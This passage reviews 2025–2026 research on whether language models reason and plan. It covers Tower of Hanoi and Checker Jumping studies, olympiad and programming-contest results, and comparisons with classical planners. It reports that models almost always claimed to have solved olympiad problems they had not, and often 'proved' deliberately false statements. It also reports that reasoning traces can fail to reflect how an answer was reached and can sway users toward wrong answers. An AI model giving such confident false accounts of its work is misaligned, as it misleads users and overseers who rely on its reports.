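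The failures could have other causes. The prompts in the tool experiment contained the full history of moves, including the bad ones, and Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning tend to repeat errors that appear in their prompts. The usual shortcut for the puzzle also requires knowing the previous move, since every other move is of the smallest disk. A model that receives only a position has to use a harder method. Single runs of two models with their reasoning turned off are weak evidence for Su and colleagues' conclusion that apparent reasoning is mostly the execution of likely patterns "rather than genuine reasoning".

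### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a group at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin took the same idea of splitting up the puzzle much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model.

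For each move, the system works like this:

1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more likely to be wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then passes the new position to the next call.

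Voting makes it possible to complete a million moves. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins a vote that requires a margin of k with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). At 99.9% accuracy and a margin of three, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 99.9%, compared with effectively zero without voting.

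Voting works only if the errors are largely random, and they mostly were. When the group ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, the program settled nearly all the moves within a few votes, although one took 18 rounds.

In MAKER, people chose how to divide the task and supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program kept the record and counted the votes. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle on its own. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means finding a strategy, from execution, and say that their experiment tests only execution.

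Two smaller findings in the MAKER paper matter more for the dispute over Apple's study. When prompted for a strategy without being given one, models most often produced the one MAKER uses, so they could supply a method for this puzzle themselves. The error rate for a single move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. A model that had learned to handle only small puzzles should have become worse at individual moves in large ones.

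### Steps that voting cannot fix

Four months later, two researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL found a puzzle on which this approach fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with a strategy for each in the prompt. The Checker Jumping prompt included instructions for recognizing a safe next move, which Apple's earlier prompt lacked.

In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any single move wrong at most 8% of the time. Each error rate comes from only 25 samples, so 8% means two mistakes. Voting can correct errors this rare. In Checker Jumping, the model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking more votes on those few moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

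When the models failed, they had usually chosen a correct move but written down the resulting board incorrectly. On the moves each found hardest, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The main problem was keeping count of repeated symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test this.

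The difficulty of a move also depended on where the model started. In a puzzle with 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when the prompt began at that move, but every time when the prompt began two moves earlier. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone.

Their method, LEAD, uses this. When a model's answers about a move disagree, LEAD has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes the votes from these longer sequences. The table shows how often o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with each method.

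| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 13 checkers of each color, a solution took about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting. Still, the score rose when Pushkin and Abbé worked around an obstacle they had identified, which is good evidence that the model could already make the moves it had been getting wrong.

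### Newer models on nine puzzles

The models in these experiments had a lot of help that Apple's models did not. In April 2026 Utsho and colleagues published a test closer to Apple's, in which newer models had to solve whole puzzles by themselves. The test covers nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at five or more levels of difficulty, with all-or-nothing scoring.

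GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70%. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail at the third. But both top models failed on the harder versions of some puzzles. At level four of Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed for four of the six models, including GPT-5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 continued to do well.

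This is hard to compare with Apple's results because the paper never gives the number of disks at each level. The paper also counts an answer as a collapse if the model did not finish within its token budget, which for Tower of Hanoi could again mean that the list of moves was too long. Oddly, only two of the six models solved even the easiest Sudoku, possibly because of the required format, a string of 81 characters. Rubik's Cube may have been much easier than it looks, because the models received the list of turns that had scrambled the cube and could solve it by undoing those turns in reverse order.

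Utsho and colleagues proposed in advance that accuracy should fall gradually if models were following real algorithms, and that an abrupt collapse would point to pattern matching. But the same paper estimates the chance of completing L moves as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each move right. By that formula, a model that follows the right algorithm with a small error rate will also fail abruptly.

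### What kind of limit this is

For Tower of Hanoi, the evidence mostly favors a limit on carrying out the steps rather than on finding the method. Models can state a correct method, they make individual moves about equally well in small and large puzzles, and a system that corrects random errors can continue for a million moves. Apple's finding that giving models the algorithm did not help is also consistent with this.

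The failures still matter, because someone who gives a model a long task needs it to finish the task. Models may also lack a general understanding of the puzzle. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, got stuck in loops with four disks. A model could have learned a recipe for the standard starting position and still be unable to recover from an unusual one.

The limit has moved since Apple's study. GPT-5 could add five times as many numbers in one reply as Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé tested, could handle longer Checker Jumping puzzles than o4-mini. The trend is similar outside puzzles. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Those tasks require much more than execution, and they often let a model notice and fix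 its mistakes.

The limit moves, which the phrase "fundamental barriers" does not suggest, but it will not disappear, because any system with a constant error rate above zero will fail on a long enough puzzle if nothing corrects its errors. The same is true of a person working with pencil and paper. Finding a size at which accuracy reaches zero is therefore weak evidence about reasoning ability. A better test would start reasoning models from unfamiliar legal positions that need only a few moves to solve, then add disks without lengthening the solutions. If accuracy still fell, accumulated errors could not explain it.

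## Public claims built on the 2025 failures, and how they held up

Most people learned of Apple's study from reporters and commentators, few of whom said much about output limits or error rates. The most prominent commentator was Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has criticized neural networks for decades. Within days of the study, Marcus published an essay, "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?", which more than 150,000 people read and Communications of the ACM reposted. The Guardian ran an adaptation, "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do", in which he wrote that the study was "all but eviscerating the popular notion" that language models can reason reliably.

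*New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems* described the results as new support for Marcus's long-held view. The technology writer M.G. Siegler found Marcus's essay far more nuanced than its title. Simon Willison thought the study got "way more attention than it warranted" because of its title. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) also quotes Willison as saying he cares only whether language models have useful applications today, not whether they lead to AGI.

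### Marcus's argument

Marcus criticizes language models working on their own, without a conventional program for exact calculation. His main objection is that neural networks do well on material like their training data but badly on other material, a problem called distribution shift. He has argued this since 1998, when he showed that the networks of the time failed at simple mathematics and sentence prediction outside the range they had trained on. In 1999 he reported an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extended a pattern in a way that standard networks then could not.

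On this view, Tower of Hanoi is a revealing test because a first-year student can write a program that solves it for any number of disks. A user who sees a language model do well with four disks may think it has learned a general solution, but the model may then fail at eight. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepts that bigger models might do better, but he argues that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for a given task, so users would have to test everything. This is the strongest part of the case, and it fits other researchers' findings that models' abilities are hard to predict.

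Marcus also holds that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that a machine should not be excused for forgetting to carry the one because people sometimes do. He concludes that language models "are no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms" and that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

The first conclusion is right, though it shows little about reasoning. Calculators are more reliable than mathematicians at long multiplication, but that doesn't mean mathematicians can't reason. The second conclusion is much broader, and four puzzles are little evidence for it.

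Marcus's answers to the objections are uneven. He correctly replies that the output limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, and that it is irrelevant that the study's first author was an intern. When critics pointed out that the models could write a program to solve the puzzle, he called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as code. This makes part of his position hard to test, because only a success without tools could count against it. He can treat a failure without code as evidence against language models and a success with code as evidence for neurosymbolic AI.

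### Whether people would pass

Marcus conceded that the argument has a weakness, since many people also fail Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. That fits badly with the Guardian headline about "puzzles a child can do". His essay says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice, which is plausible for a few real disks on real pegs. The child can see the position after every move and undo a mistake, while the models Apple tested could not do either.

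Lawrence Chan, who had repeated part of Apple's experiment, replied that Marcus was setting a standard that people fail. Chan almost certainly could not write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand without an error, and would write a program instead, as the models tend to do. By the study's logic, Chan would lack general reasoning. People have a kind of intelligence that works in many fields, and it includes noticing when a program would do a job better. Chan argued that this is the kind that matters for claims that language models have fundamental limits.

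Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led Apple's study, told Marcus that the team was not claiming that humans have no limits. Mirzadeh argued that the models did no better when given the algorithm, so "their process is not logical and intelligent". This is a better argument than the comparison with calculators, but the models apparently already knew the algorithm.

Marcus's standard is a poor test of whether something can reason, because most people would fail it. It does make sense for deciding what to trust with a power grid, where an error does harm even if a person would have made it too.

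### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Two other low scores from 2025 seemed to support the same conclusion as Apple's. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported the first, after testing reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad has six problems that require full proofs, while the AIME, on which such models already did very well, requires only numerical answers.

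The researchers gave the models the problems within hours of their release, which made leakage very unlikely. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges graded each problem, from a panel of four who had all been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. They scored each solution out of seven points and could give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the results.

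None of the first six models scored above 5%. A later version of the paper covers 11 models. The best, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, scored 30%. Three of the top four came out after the problems were public, so leakage may have helped them. Most of their points came from the two easiest problems.

The models' outputs almost always included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not. Some errors also seemed to come from training. Developers often reward a reasoning model for a final answer that a program can check, and they tell it to put that answer in a box. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly derived that the answer was all even numbers, then boxed only the number 2.

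An April 2025 version of the paper called current models "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". That described the tested models fairly, and the word "current" limited the claim to them. Petrov and colleagues had less evidence for their suggestion that existing training methods might be insufficient, since they had not trained any models.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more careful point than many who cited the result. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, they wrote that a low score on such hard problems is nothing to be ashamed of, but that the models never reporting they couldn't solve a problem was the real trouble. An AI researcher had accused Petrov's team of faking the results and posted an invalid proof by o3 as evidence. Davis and Marcus considered this a good example of the danger because the proof had convinced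 him.

The economist Kevin Bryan objected that better prompts would have raised the scores. Davis and Marcus answered that anyone making that claim should demonstrate it, and that the contestants did not need to be told to think hard. A writer at the research group Epoch AI argued in March that models were close to solving many of the Olympiad's problems despite their low scores, according to the group's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025).

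### Zero on the hardest programming problems

The second result came from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, which appeared in June 2025, shortly after Apple's study. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from leading programming contests, each before any solutions appeared online. They sorted the problems by their difficulty ratings on the contest site Codeforces, where a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating. They classed problems rated above 3,000 as "hard", and more than 99.9% of contestants cannot solve them.

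All 20 models scored zero on the hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy ones and 53% of the medium ones with one attempt at each and no tools. Its overall rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

Marcus called this "still more converging evidence" and wrote that performance on hard problems drops to zero once researchers control for leakage. But the researchers controlled for leakage in the same way at every difficulty level, and o4-mini-high still solved more than half of the medium problems, so the drop to zero came from difficulty.

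A person with the same rating would also have scored about zero. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a contestant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

For a rating of 2,116, this gives about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and less for anything harder. The score of zero shows that o4-mini-high was well below the best human programmers, contrary to what some people claim, but it is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models.

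Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores seemed to come from precise coding and tool use, "not superior reasoning". They compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in coding. This suggests that o3-mini usually failed because it lacked the right idea, unlike the models in Tower of Hanoi, which apparently knew the method. However, because the comparison used equal numbers of failures, a contestant who made fewer coding errors would necessarily show more errors of other kinds.

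Other results in the paper favor reasoning. R1's rating on counting problems was nearly 1,400 points higher than V3's, its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning helped much less on problems that depend on a single clever observation. The researchers left open whether this was an inherent limit or whether better models would at some point improve sharply. Much of what others wrote about the zero score omitted that caution.

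*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from the same month, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared models' results with the medal thresholds of past contests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini would have won medals. Solutions to past contests are online, so leakage is a bigger concern in this study. The two studies also measured different things, since a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problems.

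### What happened next

In July 2025, four months after the USA Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. In a statement reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI says its model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. That describes a language model on its own, the kind of system Marcus had doubted. OpenAI also says it went beyond training on answers that are easy to check. If so, the low scores in March had a cause that developers could remove.

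The medals called for some caution. Epoch AI pointed out that five of the six problems were unusually manageable and the sixth was extremely hard, so the contest revealed little about performance on problems of intermediate difficulty. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quoted the IMO's president saying that the organization could not validate the companies' methods. It also quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

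Programming results changed just as quickly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. By 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 2,887, up from 2,116 for o4-mini-high. By the same formula, a contestant rated 2,887 would solve about a third of problems rated 3,000. The page gives no separate score for hard problems, so it does not show how far models' scores on them have risen from zero.

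*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same group as "Proof or Bluff?", reports newer models' results on the 2026 USA Olympiad. GPT-5.5 scored 98% and GPT-5.4 scored 95%. On the 2025 exam, the best model released beforehand had scored just under 5%. Progress was uneven, though, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47% in 2026.

That July, two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu), achieved perfect scores at the IMO. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) covers RedNote's result. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human help and that the organizers graded its solutions, which partly answers the doubts about 2025.

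Buzzard's objection that contests are not research became much weaker in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, to another long-standing conjecture. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

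### Which claims survived

In June 2025, Marcus quoted with approval a software engineer's remark that language models "are decent solvers of already solved problems". He added that on anything except familiar problems without wrinkles, "they are suspect". The engineer's remark is now false, because models have solved these conjectures, which nobody had solved before. Leakage cannot explain these results, because there was no solution to leak. Some skeptics still stress it, as "Why machines will still not rule the world" does in 2026.

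The claim that models were inadequate for rigorous mathematics was accurate for the models of early 2025, but it is now wrong if repeated without that date. The score of zero on hard programming problems is likewise out of date as evidence that models cannot solve new and difficult ones.

Marcus also predicted "scores of papers" reinforcing Apple's results. Some later papers found similar collapses, including in newer models, but others showed that much of the difficulty came from carrying out long procedures and that better models could manage longer ones.

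Davis and Marcus's warning about false proofs has held up much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models to prove 87 statements from recent mathematics papers, each altered to make it false. A model passed if it noticed the error or said it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect Olympiad proofs, yet most of the time it claimed to have proved the false statement. Asking for a proof probably encouraged this, but researchers who use these models will often ask for one too.

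Models also remained sensitive to wording after the contest results. Several leading models of 2026 still answered altered riddles as if they contained the familiar trick. Olympiad problems are new, but they are carefully worded and follow conventions common in the training data, so a perfect score shows little about how a model will handle a familiar question with one detail changed.

The contests also don't settle Marcus's doubts about AGI. They test mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and developers can train on large numbers of problems, while AGI as he conceives it requires reliability everywhere. Some of the successes also used more than a model alone. DeepSeek's model scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics contest, with the help of a separate program that organized its work. If AGI comes from systems like that, Marcus could fairly say that language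 models did not get there on their own, but that is a much narrower claim than saying they had been dealt a knockout blow.

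## Reasoning models against classical planners, 2025 and 2026

The largest Blocksworld problems given to o1-preview in 2024 had 20 blocks. Classical planners can handle hundreds of blocks, and they also solve problems about elevators, satellites and delivery trucks. In 2025 researchers began giving reasoning models and planners the same problems from this wider range.

### 63% against 98% in July 2025

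Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on 93 problems from past International Planning Competitions. Fast Downward solved 98% of them. The best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on, each solved 63.4%.

| Domain | Problems | Fast Downward | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average length of Fast Downward's plans |
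|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Blocksworld | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| Satellite | 20 | 20 | 14 | 17 | 40 |
| Tidybot | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Barman | 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 99 |

The two models solved every Blocksworld problem but almost none of the Tidybot problems, in which robots tidy a house. Plan length doesn't explain the difference, because the models solved most of the Satellite problems, whose plans were just as long.

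The test may have made the models look worse than they were. The prompt required a reason and a confirmation for every action, which made the answers much longer, and two Gemini models sometimes ran out of output tokens. o1 sometimes classified a problem as unsolvable and returned no plan, apparently most often in Tidybot. On the other hand, the problems came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014 and had long been public. Eight of the nine models solved at least 90% of the elevator problems, and Goebel and Zips suspected that the models had seen that domain in training.

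They concluded that the results "underscore fundamental challenges" in using language models to plan for robots. They also called their evaluation a snapshot, which was more accurate, because all nine models they tested had come out by February 2025 and newer ones soon did much better.

### New tasks with up to 477 blocks

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025) is the most thorough comparison so far. It tested DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 against LAMA, a strong classical planner. A May 2026 revision added newer models and changed the title to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

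They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

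GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1, an ordinary model that OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5, a reasoning model released four months later, solved 205. These results support Subbarao Kambhampati's distinction between ordinary language models and reasoning models, since an ordinary model from 2025 still failed almost all of the tasks.

| System | Tasks solved, usual names | Tasks solved, random names |
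|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Best planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

### The random-string test

The last column is direct evidence about Kambhampati's argument that models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, object and predicate (a property or relation, such as "clear" or "on") with a random string, so a fact like "block 1 is on block 2" might become "qzv kf3 w8d".

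Replacing familiar names with random ones had earlier cut GPT-4's score on PlanBench to nearly zero. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and R1 about 40% fewer, so both still relied on familiar names to some extent. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, and its total of 231 was three short of the best classical planner's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance also fell by only 6% overall. With random names, it solved more Blocksworld tasks (28 instead of 21) but far fewer tasks in Miconic, an elevator domain (9 instead of 23). Some of this variation is probably chance, because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the tasks with random names. Familiar names apparently reduced the amount of reasoning it needed, though it could often solve the tasks without them.

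Defenders of the retrieval theory can fairly point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone. Blocksworld, for example, has four actions with a distinctive pattern of preconditions and effects. A model that has read about it many times can identify it whatever its parts are called, and could then recall the usual strategy.

However, recognition cannot account for all of Gemini's score. Even if Gemini solved all 180 tasks in the four domains it recognized, it must also have solved at least 51 of the 180 tasks in the other four. Some of those 51 could have involved recall too, since a model may use a resemblance that it never mentions. A model that recognizes a domain still has to apply the strategy to a new arrangement of objects without a single illegal move. GPT-4 mostly failed at this even when it had a key to the renamed blocks.

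The random-string results therefore contradict the strong form of the retrieval argument, in which a correct plan is a lucky reconstruction of training text. They are compatible with a weaker form, in which models, like people, plan better when they can draw on strategies they have read about.

### Whether the new title claims too much

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is 11 tasks out of 360, which is small enough to be chance. "Rival" is a fair word for a result that close, but the total depends heavily on which domains the test includes. The first version of the paper gives these figures for each domain, out of 45 tasks:

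| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 28 | 21 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several rovers | 34 | 14 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | 21 | 15 |
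| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA's total because of its results in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. In the revised version, planners still clearly win in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic.

Spanner exposes a weakness in LAMA. A worker walks down a one-way corridor toward a set of nuts, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. LAMA estimates its distance from the goal by ignoring the facts that actions make false. Under this simplification a spanner never wears out, so one appears to be enough for all the nuts, and LAMA's estimate doesn't favor collecting the rest. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks, which takes little more than recognizing that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. That is a real success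 for the model, but a test with fewer domains like this one would have favored the planner.

The models' failures probably have more than one cause. In Miconic, an elevator can carry passengers one at a time, so GPT-5's failures there look like slips in very long plans. The largest task has 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan has 1,438 actions. Sokoban requires looking ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and LAMA solved nearly half.

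Planners are also far cheaper to run. LAMA runs on an ordinary computer and used one processor core, while Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. GPT-5 cost $100.47 for the whole experiment, or about 14 cents a task if that covers both versions of the 360 tasks. That is a third of what o1-preview had cost per problem on problems with three to five blocks.

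The models also can't guarantee valid plans, as a correct planner does, so a validator has to check their plans before anyone can rely on them. Planners still lead in optimal planning, where the plan must be the shortest or otherwise best possible. The revised title is accurate about how many tasks the systems solved when any valid plan counted. It claims too much if readers take it to mean that language models can replace planners, which the first version of the paper explicitly says it does not claim.

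Some planning researchers are more interested in dividing the work between language models and planners. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward having a language model write a planner. The planner can then solve many problems with little or no further use of the model, which avoids most of the cost of running the model on each one.

### Shortest plans for simple towers

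*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, seems to challenge the planners' lead in optimal planning. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks. LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems.

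The comparison favors the model in two ways. The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems also have a simple structure, because each tower contains at most one block that matters. The shortest plan clears that block in each tower and then builds the goal tower, so its length is

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. In one example, block 3 has to go on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three, so the plan needs 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 actions. A short program could write such plans instantly. The planners failed because they used general search and did not exploit this structure. Gemini did exploit it, which is impressive, but that doesn't show that it can search better than a planner on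 problems that require search.

Bohnet and colleagues also tried a version with two goal blocks in each tower, which the simple method does not solve optimally. Gemini still found valid plans for about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Even in the easier version, only about a third of the valid plans were optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models follow the optimal length "with near-perfect precision".

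The paper also overstates the earlier results. It credits language models with valid plans of 1,194 steps for problems with up to 477 blocks. But in the first version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues, LAMA found the 1,194-step plan, and the largest task in the set had 477 blocks. The models did produce several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

The DeepMind study adds to the evidence against retrieval. DeepMind's researchers rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a network of nodes, with no mention of blocks or stacking. Gemini still found shortest plans, although it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150.

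### Agents that choose one step at a time

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning alone cannot make language model agents, which act, see what happens and then act again, plan well over many steps. The argument depends on defining reasoning as choosing, at each step, the action with the best score for that step alone.

They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose action A scores higher than action B now, but A leads to a dead end and B leads to a reward of 1,000. The agent picks A and gets nothing. Since the score doesn't reflect later steps, the missed reward has no upper limit. Considering several promising sequences at once doesn't solve the problem if the agent still ranks them by the same kind of score.

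The proof is sound, but a reasoning model can fall outside it by writing out where A and B lead before choosing between them, because it is then no longer using only the immediate score. The main experiments used ordinary models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on questions that require following links through a database of facts. The paper's method, FLARE, simulates a few steps ahead, compares the outcomes, takes only the first action and plans again. On the hardest of three question sets, it raised the average score from 59.8% to 71.8%. Agents that chose step by step recovered from their first mistake 5.4% of the time, compared with 29.7% for FLARE.

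One result in the paper counts against the claim in its title. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Wang and colleagues list the trained agent as having partial lookahead. If training can teach a model to look ahead, the limit they describe applies to one way of choosing actions, which reasoning models don't have to use.

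A broader test gives better reason to worry about agents. In October 2026, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* compared how four models did when planning in advance and when acting as agents. Taken together, the models succeeded less often as agents in every domain, even though an agent can see the result of each action. The same was true in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and domain. Su and colleagues had found much the same in Tower of Hanoi. A good score for plans written in advance is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well as an agent.

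### Kambhampati's current position

Kambhampati remains a skeptic, but his view of what models can do has changed. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he wrote that nothing about language models suggested they could do "any type of principled reasoning". The announcement of his September 2025 talk, *(How) Do LLMs Reason?*, still calls reasoning and planning the "Achilles heel" of language models, but treats reasoning models as a newer approach. In a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2026, his group credited reasoning models with leading recent advances in planning.

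The group explains this progress through its earlier proposal, LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and an outside program checks them. Developers train reasoning models in a similar way, using a program to check the model's answers and reinforcement learning to make the correct ones more likely. On this account, the checker's knowledge ends up inside the model. The explanation is plausible, but it is also a large concession, because a model trained this way can produce valid plans for new problems without a checker.

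Kambhampati now mainly criticizes how people interpret reasoning traces. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They accept that writing a trace improves the answers, but they argue that nobody should assume the text is a logical derivation of the answer or an explanation that a user can trust.

The best evidence comes from the group's experiments with mazes, which it describes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) and related work. The researchers trained transformers on mazes together with the correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether each trace is valid. The experiments had several striking results:

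- The models often gave a correct path after an invalid trace.
- Models trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that the trace had nothing to do with the problem, did as well as the others or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces.
- Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without necessarily making the traces more valid.
- A model trained on complicated mazes failed on an empty grid with no walls, where the path is obvious, and often wrote an extremely long trace first.

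The last result also weakens Apple's use of trace length as a measure of effort. In a separate study, the group found that showing users a model's trace made them more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

These experiments show that a trace can help a model without being valid reasoning, but not that GPT-5 or Gemini works this way, since the maze models learned a single task by imitation. Bohnet and colleagues found some evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's traces do reflect valid reasoning. The model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem, and its visible reasoning correctly listed the blocks it had to move. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that Google shows users only a summary of the trace, which may not reflect the original, and that in the maze experiments trace length tracked difficulty only on familiar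 kinds of problem. Without the full traces of the leading commercial models, outside researchers cannot determine whether those traces are valid reasoning.

The dispute about reasoning traces is separate from the question of whether models can plan. The plan validator VAL accepted 231 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for tasks with random names, and those plans are valid regardless of what the model wrote beforehand.

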